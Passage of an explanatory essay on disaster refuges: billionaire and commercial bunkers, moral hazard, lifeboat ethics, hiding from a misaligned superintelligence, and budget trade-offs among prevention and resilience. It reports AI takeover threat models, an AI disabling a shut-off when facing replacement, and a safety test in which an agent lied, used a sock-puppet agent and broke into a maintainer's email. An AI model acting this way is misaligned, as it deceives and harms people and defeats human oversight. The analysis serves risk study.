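If G is 100, S is 60 and F is 0, the AI would need a better than 60% chance of success. Resilience could deter it by lowering that chance to 60% or less. But if the AI expected people to replace it soon, S might be only 5, and a 6% chance would be enough. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI facing replacement might take large risks.

Deterrence could also backfire. An AI that knew people were building a reliable shut-off might act before they finished it, or try to disable it. Even excellent defences would not deter an overconfident AI, and an AI that was almost certain to win would have little to fear from them. Raising S might help where better defences do not. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of retired models would raise S slightly, provided the models believe the promise and care about it.

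## Private bunkers of the wealthy

Several people who lead or finance AI companies have made private preparations for a catastrophe, and other rich people buy places in commercial bunkers. Press coverage often mixes information from planning documents with rumour. One ethical worry about private shelters is that people who expect to survive a disaster may do less to prevent it.

### What the records show

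The best-documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In December 2023 the magazine *Wired* reported, partly from planning documents, that his ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai would include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet (465 square metres) with its own energy and food supplies. Smith (2024) adds in *Fortune* that *Wired* also described an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door.

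Zuckerberg agrees that the space exists but calls it a hurricane shelter, according to The Express Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg clarifies rumors about underground bunker in Hawaii*. This is plausible, since Hurricane Iniki wrecked much of Kauai in 1992. The News International reports that, according to a spokesperson, the county had once given residents a tax break for hurricane-proof rooms. The story that he is building "a vast underground city" is speculation by construction workers and locals, and the *Wired* reporter who saw the plans found nothing on that scale. The estate had grown to more than 2,300 acres by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

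Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has New Zealand citizenship but no known bunker there. The Department of Internal Affairs' *New Zealand Citizenship of Mr Peter Thiel* (2017) confirms that a minister approved his application in June 2011 under a clause for exceptional cases. He had spent 12 days in the country, according to RNZ's *US billionaire spent 12 days in NZ before citizenship* (2017). Applicants normally need to have spent more than 1,300 days there over five years.

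Thiel later bought land near Lake Wānaka and applied to build a lodge 330 metres long. RTÉ calls the complex "bunker-like" because its buildings would have sat inside the hills. The plans described in RNZ's *US billionaire Peter Thiel ‘abandons’ Lake Wānaka lodge build* (2024) sound more like a hotel, with rooms for up to 30 guests and a building for meditation. The Otago Daily Times' *Billionaire Thiel’s plans for luxury lodge rejected* reports that a council panel refused permission because the lodge would dominate a protected landscape. Thiel lost his appeal and seems to have abandoned the project in 2024.

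In 2026 Thiel bought a $12 million house in Buenos Aires and moved his family to Argentina, at least temporarily. The *Washington Times* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that his reasons were taxes, nuclear war and AI. A family that moved to Argentina early would probably improve its chances in a nuclear war, because the country exports a great deal of food and is far from the likely targets. It would still not avoid the effects of the war, as *The Nation* points out.

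The evidence about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, dates from a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, excerpted by SFist (2016). He said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and some land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. In a pandemic, he planned to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. But after New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, Altman probably could not have entered, although Thiel could have as a citizen.

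In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." In her account, he expected governments to compete fiercely for the technology and thought its creators would need protection. Neither he nor OpenAI responded when Fortune (2025) asked about it, and there is no public evidence that the company built one.

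*Der Spiegel* and *Bild* returned to the subject in late 2026, mostly with older material. Judging by the summaries in Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) and РБК's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), the *Spiegel* article relied on the Kauai shelter and Altman's old list. A summary by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва, *Bild*, reports rising demand for shelters and repeats an estimate that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some kind of "apocalypse insurance". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave the *New Yorker* that figure as a guess in 2017. Stacy (2026), in *THE BUNKER CLASS*, quotes him comparing the decision to buying a holiday home, so his guess covered more than bunkers.

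### What commercial bunkers offer

The prices and claims for Oppidum and Vivos come mainly from InsideHook's *The Billionaires and Their Doomsday Bunkers* (2024), and those for Survival Condo from Evan Osnos's 2017 *New Yorker* article. Ulrik Horn's company, Fonix, sells shelters designed to protect against engineered germs, and their price comes from Huxiu.

| Seller | Price | Claimed capacity | Claimed endurance |
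|---|---|---|---|
| Oppidum, largest model | From $60 million | Five bedrooms | As long as the owner needs |
| Survival Condo, Kansas | $1.5 million for half a floor, $3 million for a whole one | About 75 people | At least five years |
| Vivos, South Dakota | About $35,000, plus $1,000 a year | "Thousands" in 575 bunkers | Depends on what buyers store |
| Fonix | $39,000 | A small group | A year of food in Horn's published design |

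Larry Hall spent about $20 million developing Survival Condo in a former missile silo, or roughly $270,000 per person. That is about a fiftieth of Jebari's lowest estimate for an underground refuge. Hall told Osnos that fish tanks and indoor vegetables could sustain the residents indefinitely. This is hard to believe, because even the specialists who ran Lunar Palace 1 produced only 73% of their food.

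The concrete structure is the most credible part of these products. Armies built both the silo and the Vivos bunkers to withstand explosions. But the Vivos bunkers stored ammunition and had no toilets, wells or air filters, so the buyer has to add them. Swiss authorities test and approve the doors and filters in their country's shelters. No commercial seller appears to have tested a bunker by shutting a full group of residents inside for the advertised length of stay.

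Some people build their own shelters instead of buying from bunker companies. Huxiu describes an AI researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who planned to put together a shelter with a plant-growing tent, several filters and three years of food for less than $10,000. He later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

### Distance, doctors and guards

A missile can reach the United States from Russia in about half an hour. A flight from San Francisco takes around three hours to Kansas and about thirteen to New Zealand. A distant bunker is therefore useless in a surprise attack unless the owner already lives there. In a slower crisis the owner could leave early, but would need a pilot willing to go, probably with the pilot's own family on board.

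Medical care is a problem even for young, healthy residents. About one person in 1,000 gets appendicitis each year, so a group of 75 has about a 31% chance of at least one case over five years. Antibiotics cure many cases, but others need a surgeon. Steve Huffman, who runs Reddit, had laser eye surgery partly so that he would not depend on glasses or contact lenses in a crisis, but most medical problems can't be dealt with in advance.

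Residents also need practice to make repairs and keep up morale. John Leach, a survival psychologist, told InsideHook that owners should spend time in their bunkers before they need them. He expects those who don't to discover what they have forgotten only in a real emergency. He also thinks residents need a routine and a job to do, which may be harder for owners to arrange than physical amenities.

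The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes a different weakness, which is that bunker owners may lose control of their guards. A group of very rich men once paid him for what he thought would be a talk about the future of technology, then asked where and how to build their bunkers. One of them, the head of a brokerage firm, asked how he could keep control of his guards after a collapse. The men discussed secret combination locks on the food stores and robot guards. Rushkoff's account appears in German in Blätter's *Prepper mit Milliarden* (2025). It is one writer's story about people he does not name, so it cannot show how common such worries are.

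The brokerage head was right to worry, though. His guards obey him because he pays them, and after a collapse his money might be worthless while they still had the weapons. If the guards could easily take over, he would have to offer each of them about as much food and safety as they could get by force, which would leave him with little more than an equal share. A secret lock would not change this much, since armed guards could force him to open it. It would also endanger everyone, because nobody else could reach the food if he died.

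Rushkoff advised owners to earn their guards' loyalty by treating them well now, before a catastrophe. Owners could also promise the guards' families places in the bunker. Both steps would move the bunker from a private possession towards a small community.

### Does a bunker make its owner careless?

Economists use the term "moral hazard" when people take less care to prevent a loss because they have protection from it. Nobody seems to have tested whether bunkers have this effect, so the evidence comes from other kinds of protection, and it is mixed:

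- **Cars.** Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that compulsory car insurance in American states led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care.
- **Banks.** Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) found that countries with formal deposit insurance were more likely to have banking crises, especially where regulation was weak.
- **Floods.** Paul Hudson and colleagues (2017) compared German and American households and found little sign that flood insurance made people neglect precautions. Cautious people often did both.
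- **Climate.** Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some German participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Those participants did not spend less on offsetting their carbon emissions than the others.

The banking result is the closest to the case of an AI company, because bank managers control a risk whose costs fall largely on others. But a failed banker can keep a house and a pension. A billionaire who survived a global catastrophe would lose most of what makes being a billionaire pleasant. For an owner who cares only about himself, and who counts death as losing everything, a bunker weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster by a fraction:

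s × v

Here s is the chance he gives the bunker of saving him, and v is how good he thinks life afterwards would be as a fraction of his life now. If he puts s at 30% and v at 20%, his incentive to prevent the disaster falls by 6%. If he believes the sellers' brochures and puts them at 90% and 50%, it falls by 45%. Because his incentive depends on what he believes rather than on how well the bunker works, the worst case is that he is confident in a bunker that wouldn't save him.

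Even a small effect could matter if the owner's decisions affect everyone. If the head of an AI company felt safer because of a bunker and let the chance of killing all of humanity rise from 1% to 1.01%, the expected number of deaths would rise by about 800,000, far more people than any private bunker holds.

Sutskever's remark is the most worrying example, because he treats the shelter as a step towards releasing a dangerous technology. It also suggests that he took the danger seriously. Henry, by contrast, works at an AI safety laboratory and gives a third of his income to organisations trying to prevent the disaster he is preparing for. The same fear can motivate both shelter-building and prevention, as it seems to in the flood study, so owning a bunker is weak evidence that someone has stopped caring about everyone else.

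In *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, Dupré objects instead that the people driving the AI race have the means to survive the consequences of their own actions. This objection would hold even if bunkers had no effect on their behaviour, because it is unfair to impose a risk on billions of people and buy protection only for oneself. But the objection applies to only a few bunker owners and does not show that a dentist who rents a Vivos bunker has wronged anybody.

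### The case for letting people build them

A shelter can serve a similar purpose to a smoke alarm or life insurance. Altman described his preparations in much this way when he told Business Insider that there was a "tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for", meaning events that are very unlikely but very harmful. A bunker is most likely to be used in a hurricane, a riot or a long power cut, and it may work well for a few weeks even if the claim that it would work for five years is unrealistic.

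Private shelters also add possible survivors at almost no public cost. Storing food in a normal year takes nothing from anyone else, because farmers have time to grow more, whereas buying the same food during a panic would empty the shops. The 75 residents of Survival Condo would come close to Hanson's minimum of one hundred survivors, but people who can afford a $3 million underground flat may be too old to have children, and possibly none of them can farm.

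Early buyers may also pay for technology that becomes cheaper later. Orders for Fonix shelters could help Horn's company learn how to make them before governments need thousands. A $60 million bunker with an art gallery is less likely to produce anything other people could use.

### Hardin's lifeboat and its critics

In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued for harsh limits on who should get help. He imagined a lifeboat with 50 people on board and room for 60, while another 100 swim in the water. Taking everyone would sink the boat, and taking ten would use up its safety margin and require somebody to choose the ten. Hardin concluded that the boat should take nobody, though anyone on board who felt guilty could give up a seat to a swimmer.

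Hardin was writing about rich and poor countries. He opposed large-scale immigration and food aid, which he expected to make poor populations grow until they suffered an even worse collapse. Since then the world's population has roughly doubled, yet famine kills far fewer people than it did in the decades before he wrote. William Murdoch and Allan Oaten replied in 1975 that countries are not separate boats, because rich ones affect how poor ones live. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Lifeboat Earth*, published the same year, that people who withhold food on a boat with enough for everyone may be killing the others, not merely letting them die, and that owning the food would not be a sufficient excuse.

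The lifeboat analogy fits a bunker better than a country, because a bunker really does have a limited supply of air and food. But how many people it can take depends on the danger. Five years of food for 75 people would feed 150 people for only two and a half years, which might be too short for a severe nuclear winter. The same food would last nearly 10,000 people through two weeks of fallout, so the bunker would run out of floor space and air long before it ran out of food. An owner who turned away neighbours during those two weeks could not justify it by a shortage of food.

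Hardin's lifeboat story also begins after the ship has sunk, when nobody can build another boat, but societies that plan for a catastrophe can still add places in refuges before it happens.

### Rules for choosing who gets in

Selling bunker places allocates them by wealth, which has little to do with need or with what survivors would require. Choosing people by skill would help a refuge function, but someone has to decide who is useful. In the early 1960s, when Seattle had too few kidney dialysis machines, a hospital committee chose patients partly by judging their income, education and value to the community. Critics objected that the committee favoured people like its own members.

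A lottery treats everyone equally but could leave a refuge without essential skills. If one person in 300 is a doctor, a random group of 150 has about a 60% chance of containing none. Jebari's proposal avoids this by adding a small expert staff to residents chosen by lot. A government could also set aside a number of places for doctors, engineers and farmers, and hold a separate lottery within each group to fill them.

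An American court considered a similar rule after the crew of an overloaded lifeboat from the *William Brown* threw more than a dozen passengers into the sea in 1841. At the trial of one sailor, Alexander Holmes, the judge told the jury that the sailors needed to handle the boat could stay, but the other sailors had no right to be saved before the passengers. He said everyone not needed to handle the boat should have drawn lots if there was time. If the same rule applied to a bunker, the engineer who runs the air supply would have a guaranteed place, while the owner might have to draw lots.

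Such a rule would be nearly impossible to enforce in a collapse, and owners who expected it would have less reason to build. Governments would do better to add shelter places beforehand. Congress largely ended the rationing of dialysis in the United States in 1972 by agreeing to pay for almost everyone who needed it. The price of one of Oppidum's largest bunkers would pay for more than 30,000 Swiss shelter places, although these would protect people for weeks instead of years. A tax on luxury bunkers could help fund such places without preventing anyone from building a bunker.

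## Hiding from a misaligned superintelligence

A private bunker might protect its owner from riots, a long blackout or a pandemic, even if an AI caused them. A misaligned superintelligence would be harder to hide from because it would be far more capable than people, its goals would conflict with human survival or control, and it could deliberately search for survivors. Beckstead counted runaway AI among the disasters that would also kill people inside a refuge. Others think such an AI might spare people or fail partway, and a refuge would help in only some of these cases.

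### What would have to go right

Suppose a superintelligence has taken control of the world. For a refuge to save humanity, all of these things would have to happen:

1. The AI does not find the refuge.
2. Nothing that the AI releases against people in general, such as a pathogen, gets inside.
3. The refuge survives whatever the AI does to the planet for its own purposes.
4. The supplies and equipment last as long as the danger does.
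5. The survivors eventually rebuild a society without the AI noticing or objecting.

The chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The product is about 3% if each probability is 50%, and about 33% if each is 80%.

The five would tend to succeed or fail together. An AI with no interest in survivors would not search for them or release anything against them, and might ignore a farming village later on. An AI determined to kill everyone would work against all five. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the AI, and building stronger shelters would do little to reduce it.

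### Records, deliveries and heat

Building a refuge leaves records, because somebody has to buy the land, apply for permits, hire diggers and order filters and food. Human reporters exposed the Greenbrier bunker and read the plans for Zuckerberg's shelter. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a record of a hiding place exists anywhere, a misaligned superintelligence will have it. The AI could also search years of old invoices, phone locations and satellite pictures, so the builders would have to hide their work from it before it existed.

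People who know the location are another weak point, since an AI could trick them into revealing it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example of such deception described by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public website, and the maintainer of the software there got in its way. The agent lied to the maintainer, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

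Sealing the refuge stops the deliveries, but its residents then have to live on what they have stored or can make. According to A. Nobody, private bunkers probably could not manage this, because their owners rely on specialists and factories that might no longer exist.

A refuge also has to get rid of heat. An underground farm that fed 150 people would give off about 2 megawatts. Buried pipes could spread this heat over a square kilometre, but it would still be about thirty times the heat that normally rises through the ground there. That is only about 1% of average sunlight, so a quick look with a thermal camera might miss it, but a search that compared years of images might find it. A refuge that relied on stored food instead might give off perhaps 100 kilowatts, close to the natural background, but stored food lasts only 20 or 30 years.

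Most existing refuges are easy to find. Every inhabited island is on a map, and Swiss shelters are in official registers. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, but they must return for food within months.

### What an AI's industry could do to the Earth

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, one participant wrote that the most common argument against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Many people live in remote, harsh places, and the AI might have no reason to pursue them. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies that those people would still face the side effects of the AI's industry, which could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

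A rough calculation shows how quickly such growth could become deadly. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at today's 20 terawatts, ran on fusion and doubled its energy use every year, after ten years it would give off about 20,000 terawatts, a sixth as much as the absorbed sunlight. This would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C, before counting feedbacks such as extra water vapour. After three more years it would heat the Earth more than the Sun does. The last doubling of human energy use took about forty years, and nobody knows how much faster an AI's could double.

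Yudkowsky and Soares expect damage on this scale. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an AI might boil the oceans to cool its computers, and might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, leaving little light for the Earth. The AI could leave a gap to let some light through, but it would have to work to keep the gap in line, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. *The Spectator* summarises the book's fictional takeover, in which crops fail under a darkened sky, the oceans boil and anyone still alive dies.

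A deep refuge with its own reactor could last for some time under a dark, frozen surface. A hot surface would be worse, because the refuge would have nowhere to send its heat.

### A hundred hidden refuges

The obvious defence against discovery is to build many refuges. Suppose there are 100, and each has a 10% chance of discovery per year, independently of the others. A particular refuge stays hidden for t years with probability 0.9ᵗ, so the chance that at least one is still hidden is:

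P = 1 − (1 − 0.9ᵗ)¹⁰⁰

It is optimistic to assume that the refuges are independent, since they may share a builder, a filter supplier or a government budget. The table also shows what happens if each discovery has a small chance of exposing all the remaining refuges.

| Years | Discoveries independent | 1% chance that a discovery exposes the rest | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 52% | 4% |
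| 25 | 99.9% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 40% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

If finding one refuge exposed all the others, building 100 refuges would be far worse than building one. A single refuge would stay hidden for nearly ten years on average, but the AI would find the first of the 100, and so all of them, after about five weeks.

Hiding refuges better helps more than building extra ones. If the yearly chance of discovery were 5% instead of 10%, and discoveries were independent, the chance that at least one refuge remained after a century would be 45%. At a 10% yearly chance of discovery, reaching 45% would take over 22,000 refuges.

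The chance that at least one refuge survives also depends on how the risk is spread among them, though. If ninety of the refuges had an 11% yearly risk and ten had a 1% risk, the average would still be 10%, but the chance that at least one lasted a century would be 99%. A few very well hidden refuges could therefore be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones. But it is hard to believe that the risk to a refuge would stay at 1% a year for a century against an AI that could learn from each refuge it found what to look for next.

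The safest arrangement would be many small groups that knew nothing about one another. But a family of six cannot repopulate the world, so the groups would have to make contact to find partners for their children.

### An opponent that does not fade

Most disasters get less dangerous with time. Fallout decays, soot falls out of the sky, and a virus dies out when it has nobody left to infect, so a refuge needs to last only until the worst is over. If the risk to a single refuge is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the refuge has about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk instead stays at 10% a year, its chance of surviving even fifty years is 0.5%.

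Mirror bacteria might never go away either, but unlike them, a superintelligence could adapt its behaviour to get past a particular filter and look for the people behind it. It could also wait, because even a refuge that recycled nearly everything would depend on machines that its residents could not replace.

Rebuilding would be the most conspicuous step. A hundred survivors would need centuries to become a million, and they could not hide their fields, smoke and lights for that long. They would also become more threatening as they recovered. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could compete with the first, so the first would have a reason to stop them early.

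One reader replied that the AI wouldn't have to kill anyone to prevent this. It could assign several AI guards to every human, which would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. But then the survivors would live under permanent supervision, with no hope of regaining control of their future.

### Would an AI spare people because it costs so little?

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that being able to spare the Earth easily would not give a superintelligence a reason to do so. It is a reply to the most common reason for optimism, that a superintelligence would have the whole solar system to exploit and so could easily leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion, would be $77, and he does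 not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

Trade doesn't solve the problem either, in Yudkowsky's view. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both sides go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but many no longer earned the cost of their hay. Likewise, an AI would gain from leaving people their share of sunlight only if they used it to produce more for the AI than the AI could produce with it.

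Christiano replied to Soares's article in the comments. He thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and he guesses that killing humanity would gain the AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting species they will never see or respecting gods they do not believe in. Even a very slight concern for people could therefore outweigh the gain from killing them.

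The two sides agree that an AI with no concern for people would probably kill them, but disagree about how likely an AI is to have a little concern. Soares thinks that giving an AI even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky add that an AI with slight concern could still do awful things, such as preserving an edited version of humanity that it liked better, or copying everyone's mind into a simulation and leaving the copies there.

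Ryan Greenblatt describes his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, as low-effort and very speculative. He estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing to expand. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

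The disagreement matters less for refuges than it seems. An AI that wanted people to survive could protect them far better than they could protect themselves. Greenblatt imagines one that destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter. The AI would then choose who went in and what happened to them there. If the AI didn't want people to survive, a human-built refuge would still have to withstand the heat and the darkness and escape the search.

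An AI might also keep people alive because it needed them. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI with long-term goals would have reason to spare people if killing everyone also doomed the AI. At first, it might depend on people to run power stations and make chips. This would protect those workers until robots could replace them, but not people in hiding.

### Are small chances worth buying?

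Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that survival is impossible. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare the title of their book to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, but that possibility is no reason to drink the poison.

Others think that small chances deserve some effort. Alexey Turchin, who proposed island and submarine refuges with Green, makes such a case in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), a public text that tries to persuade a hostile AI that sparing humanity is in its own interest. The text relies on persuasion rather than hiding, and Turchin guesses that publishing it raises humanity's chance of survival by something like 1%.

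One of Turchin's arguments is that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that waits can still do it later. Another is that the AI might be in a simulation built to test how it treats people. He calculates that the atoms in human bodies are worth less than a hundred-billionth of the AI's resources, so even a tiny chance that people will be useful, or that the AI is being tested, should outweigh the value of those atoms. If the AI spent a millionth of a galaxy's energy on people, they would have the output of about 100,000 stars.

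The AI would know that people wrote the text to influence it. It could also find equally speculative reasons to kill everyone, though Turchin thinks these are weaker. But the message costs almost nothing, so even a small effect would justify it. A refuge that offered the same 1% would be much harder to justify, because it could cost billions that might do more good elsewhere.

The anonymous forum post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* goes further. It recommends preparing however poor the odds are, as people build nuclear bunkers while also trying to prevent nuclear war, and it matches the advice to the AI's motives:

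- Against an AI that wants only raw materials, the post suggests a colony on Mars or, in the short term, a good boat, since the ocean is probably a low priority for mining.
- Against one that attacks a particular nation, it suggests moving to a neutral country.
- Against one that sees people as a threat, it suggests being harmless and adapting to the AI's rule.

The boat might help for a few years, but it would be a terrible place to live if the AI began using the oceans as coolant. Mars would offer little more than a delay, since machines can travel there more easily than people. The neutral country is the most convincing suggestion, because it would help in an ordinary war too. A commenter argues against relying on being harmless, since people kill ants all the time, and says it would be safer to be useful, or at least to take more resources to kill than the AI would gain.

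### Weaker AIs and failed takeovers

All of this assumes that the AI can achieve nearly any goal. *Lawfare*'s review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. An AI might be better than people at most things and still make mistakes, miss a well-hidden refuge or lose a war.

A less capable AI might kill more people, though, because a very powerful one could make itself safe with almost no effort. Christiano suggests that a less capable AI might carry out threats to make governments give in, or kill people because it had no gentler way to ensure they couldn't stop it. Several AIs at war with one another would also have a strong reason to seize resources quickly, and Christiano considered this the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt adds that failed attempts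 before a successful takeover could kill many people, particularly if there were many rogue AIs and one of them would benefit from a pandemic.

| What the AI does | Main danger to survivors | What a refuge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to kill everyone and searches well | Discovery | Probably only delay |
| Ignores people but keeps expanding its industry | Heat, darkness and loss of land | Some years, until conditions outside overwhelm it |
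| Ignores people and leaves the Earth habitable | Collapse of trade, power and medicine | Little, because many people outside survive too |
| Keeps some people for trade, work or its own reasons | Whatever the AI decides to do with them | Almost nothing |
| Is only modestly superhuman | War, pathogens and an imperfect search | A real chance to survive, and perhaps to help defeat the AI |
| Fails or stops after great damage | Disease, fallout or famine | As much as in the same disaster without AI |

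Greenblatt's estimates suggest how much the last two rows might matter. If an AI takeover succeeds, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die. Industrial expansion accounts for roughly 15 of the 25 points, and a specific wish to kill or alter people for about 4. The fighting and killing during the takeover itself accounts for about 5, and refuges have the best chance of reducing this part. If they halved it, the risk of extinction would fall from about 25% to between 22% and 23%, and the survivors would still live in a world that the AI controlled.

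His estimates cover only takeovers that succeed. If a takeover failed, a refuge could be much more valuable, because the survivors would have a world to come back to. But they would need to be sure the AI was gone, since one overlooked copy could start it again.

### Disasters that AI only helps to cause

Many of the AI disasters people worry about would not leave a hostile AI in control. Terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, a faulty AI warning system might help start a nuclear war, or an AI-assisted cyberattack might destroy power grids. These dangers spread and fade in the same way whether or not AI contributed to them, so islands, food stocks and sealed shelters protect against them equally well in either case.

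If a new disease had killed most of the world, the people inside a refuge might not know at first whether a person had made it with an AI's help or an AI had released it as the first step of a takeover. A shelter with good filters would save them from the disease in either case. But it would keep them safe permanently only if no hostile AI was still running, perhaps because people outside had shut it down.

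### How soon a takeover might come

Some researchers think there is little time left to build anything. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned that AI systems could well take over within three years. In his fuller explanation, given in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that even an American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable.

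If companies develop AI as fast as they can, Christiano puts the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip". He hopes governments will slow them down, but would still consider the risk extremely high even if they did. In an interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and that on the current path there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

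These are one expert's judgements, and other experts expect very capable AI much later. But a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of avoiding a takeover for the next five years would be only 31%. Five years is also a short time to dig, stock and test a refuge that has to last for decades. People could put up shelters like Horn's much faster, but these would help only against a pathogen.

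## How to divide effort, and when prevention must come first

A government that builds refuges has less money and time for arms control, laboratory safety and research on AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a simple rule for dividing a budget among prevention, response and resilience. The rule covers only extinction from a single danger, but a society may also care how many people die, what kind of world the survivors rebuild and whether people keep control of their future.

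### Halve the cheapest factor first

Because the risk from one danger is c × g × e, halving any of the three factors halves the whole risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore compare relative rather than absolute reductions, and ask which factor a planner can halve the most times with a given budget. Planners can take the easiest measures in each layer first, so further halvings usually cost more, and at some point another layer becomes better value.

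Suppose, with invented prices, that the first halving costs $1 billion for e, $2 billion for g and $4 billion for c, and that each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last. The best ways to spend three different budgets are:

| Budget | Halvings of c | Halvings of g | Halvings of e | Share of the risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $5 billion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
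| $17 billion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/64 |

Spending the whole $17 billion on e would halve the risk only four times, leaving a sixteenth of it, which is four times as much as would remain if the money were spread across the layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend substantial spending on all three layers, but only when the budget is large, because a small budget may run out before a second layer becomes worth starting on.

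A factor close to 1 can be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, it would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is near 1 and emergency services could do little to lower it. Governments would do more good by spending the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

### A pandemic and a hostile superintelligence

The following figures are also invented, but they show why the rule leads to different advice for different dangers.

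| | Pandemic | Hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| c, chance of a catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| g, chance that it becomes global | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| e, chance that it then ends in extinction | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Risk of extinction | 0.03% | 8.55% |
| Risk if prevention halves c | 0.015% | 4.28% |
| Risk with better refuges | 0.015% (e = 0.005) | 8.1% (e = 0.90) |

In the pandemic, halving e with refuges reduces the risk of extinction as much as halving c through prevention, and it may be cheaper. At Horn's prices, the materials for 300 plastic shelters would cost about $14 million, but the shelters would help only people who entered before catching the disease.

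Better refuges double the chance that anyone survives the superintelligence, from 5% to 10%, but remove only about 5% of the extinction risk. They would have to raise that chance above 50%, while the AI searched for them, to halve e, the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone. Halving c, the chance that the catastrophe happens, removes nine and a half times as much risk as the better refuges do, so prevention is better value unless it costs more than nine and a half times as much.

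Percentage reductions in risk are misleading when a planner is choosing between dangers. Removing 5% of the AI risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.45 percentage points, thirty times as much as halving the pandemic risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the division of money between dangers to later research. To divide it, a planner would need to compare absolute reductions and judge whether refuges could bring e down to 0.90 against an AI that searches well.

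### Saving lives as well as the species

A government that wants to save people now alive should favour the earlier layers more strongly. Suppose the pandemic would kill 1 billion people if it became global, or all 8 billion if it caused extinction. With the figures in the table, expected deaths are about 32 million. Halving e would prevent about 1 million of them and halving c about 16 million, although both reduce the risk of extinction equally.

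For the same cut in extinction risk, prevention saves far more lives than resilience. Resilience is still worth funding if it is much cheaper, or if nobody knows how to prevent the danger.

Counting lives also makes moral hazard more serious. If refuges halved e but made governments less careful, the risk of extinction would still fall unless c doubled. But expected deaths would rise if c increased by more than about 3.4%.

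### When one weakness affects every layer

The rule treats the layers as separate, but a measure in one can help or harm another. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but also happen to hinder terrorists.

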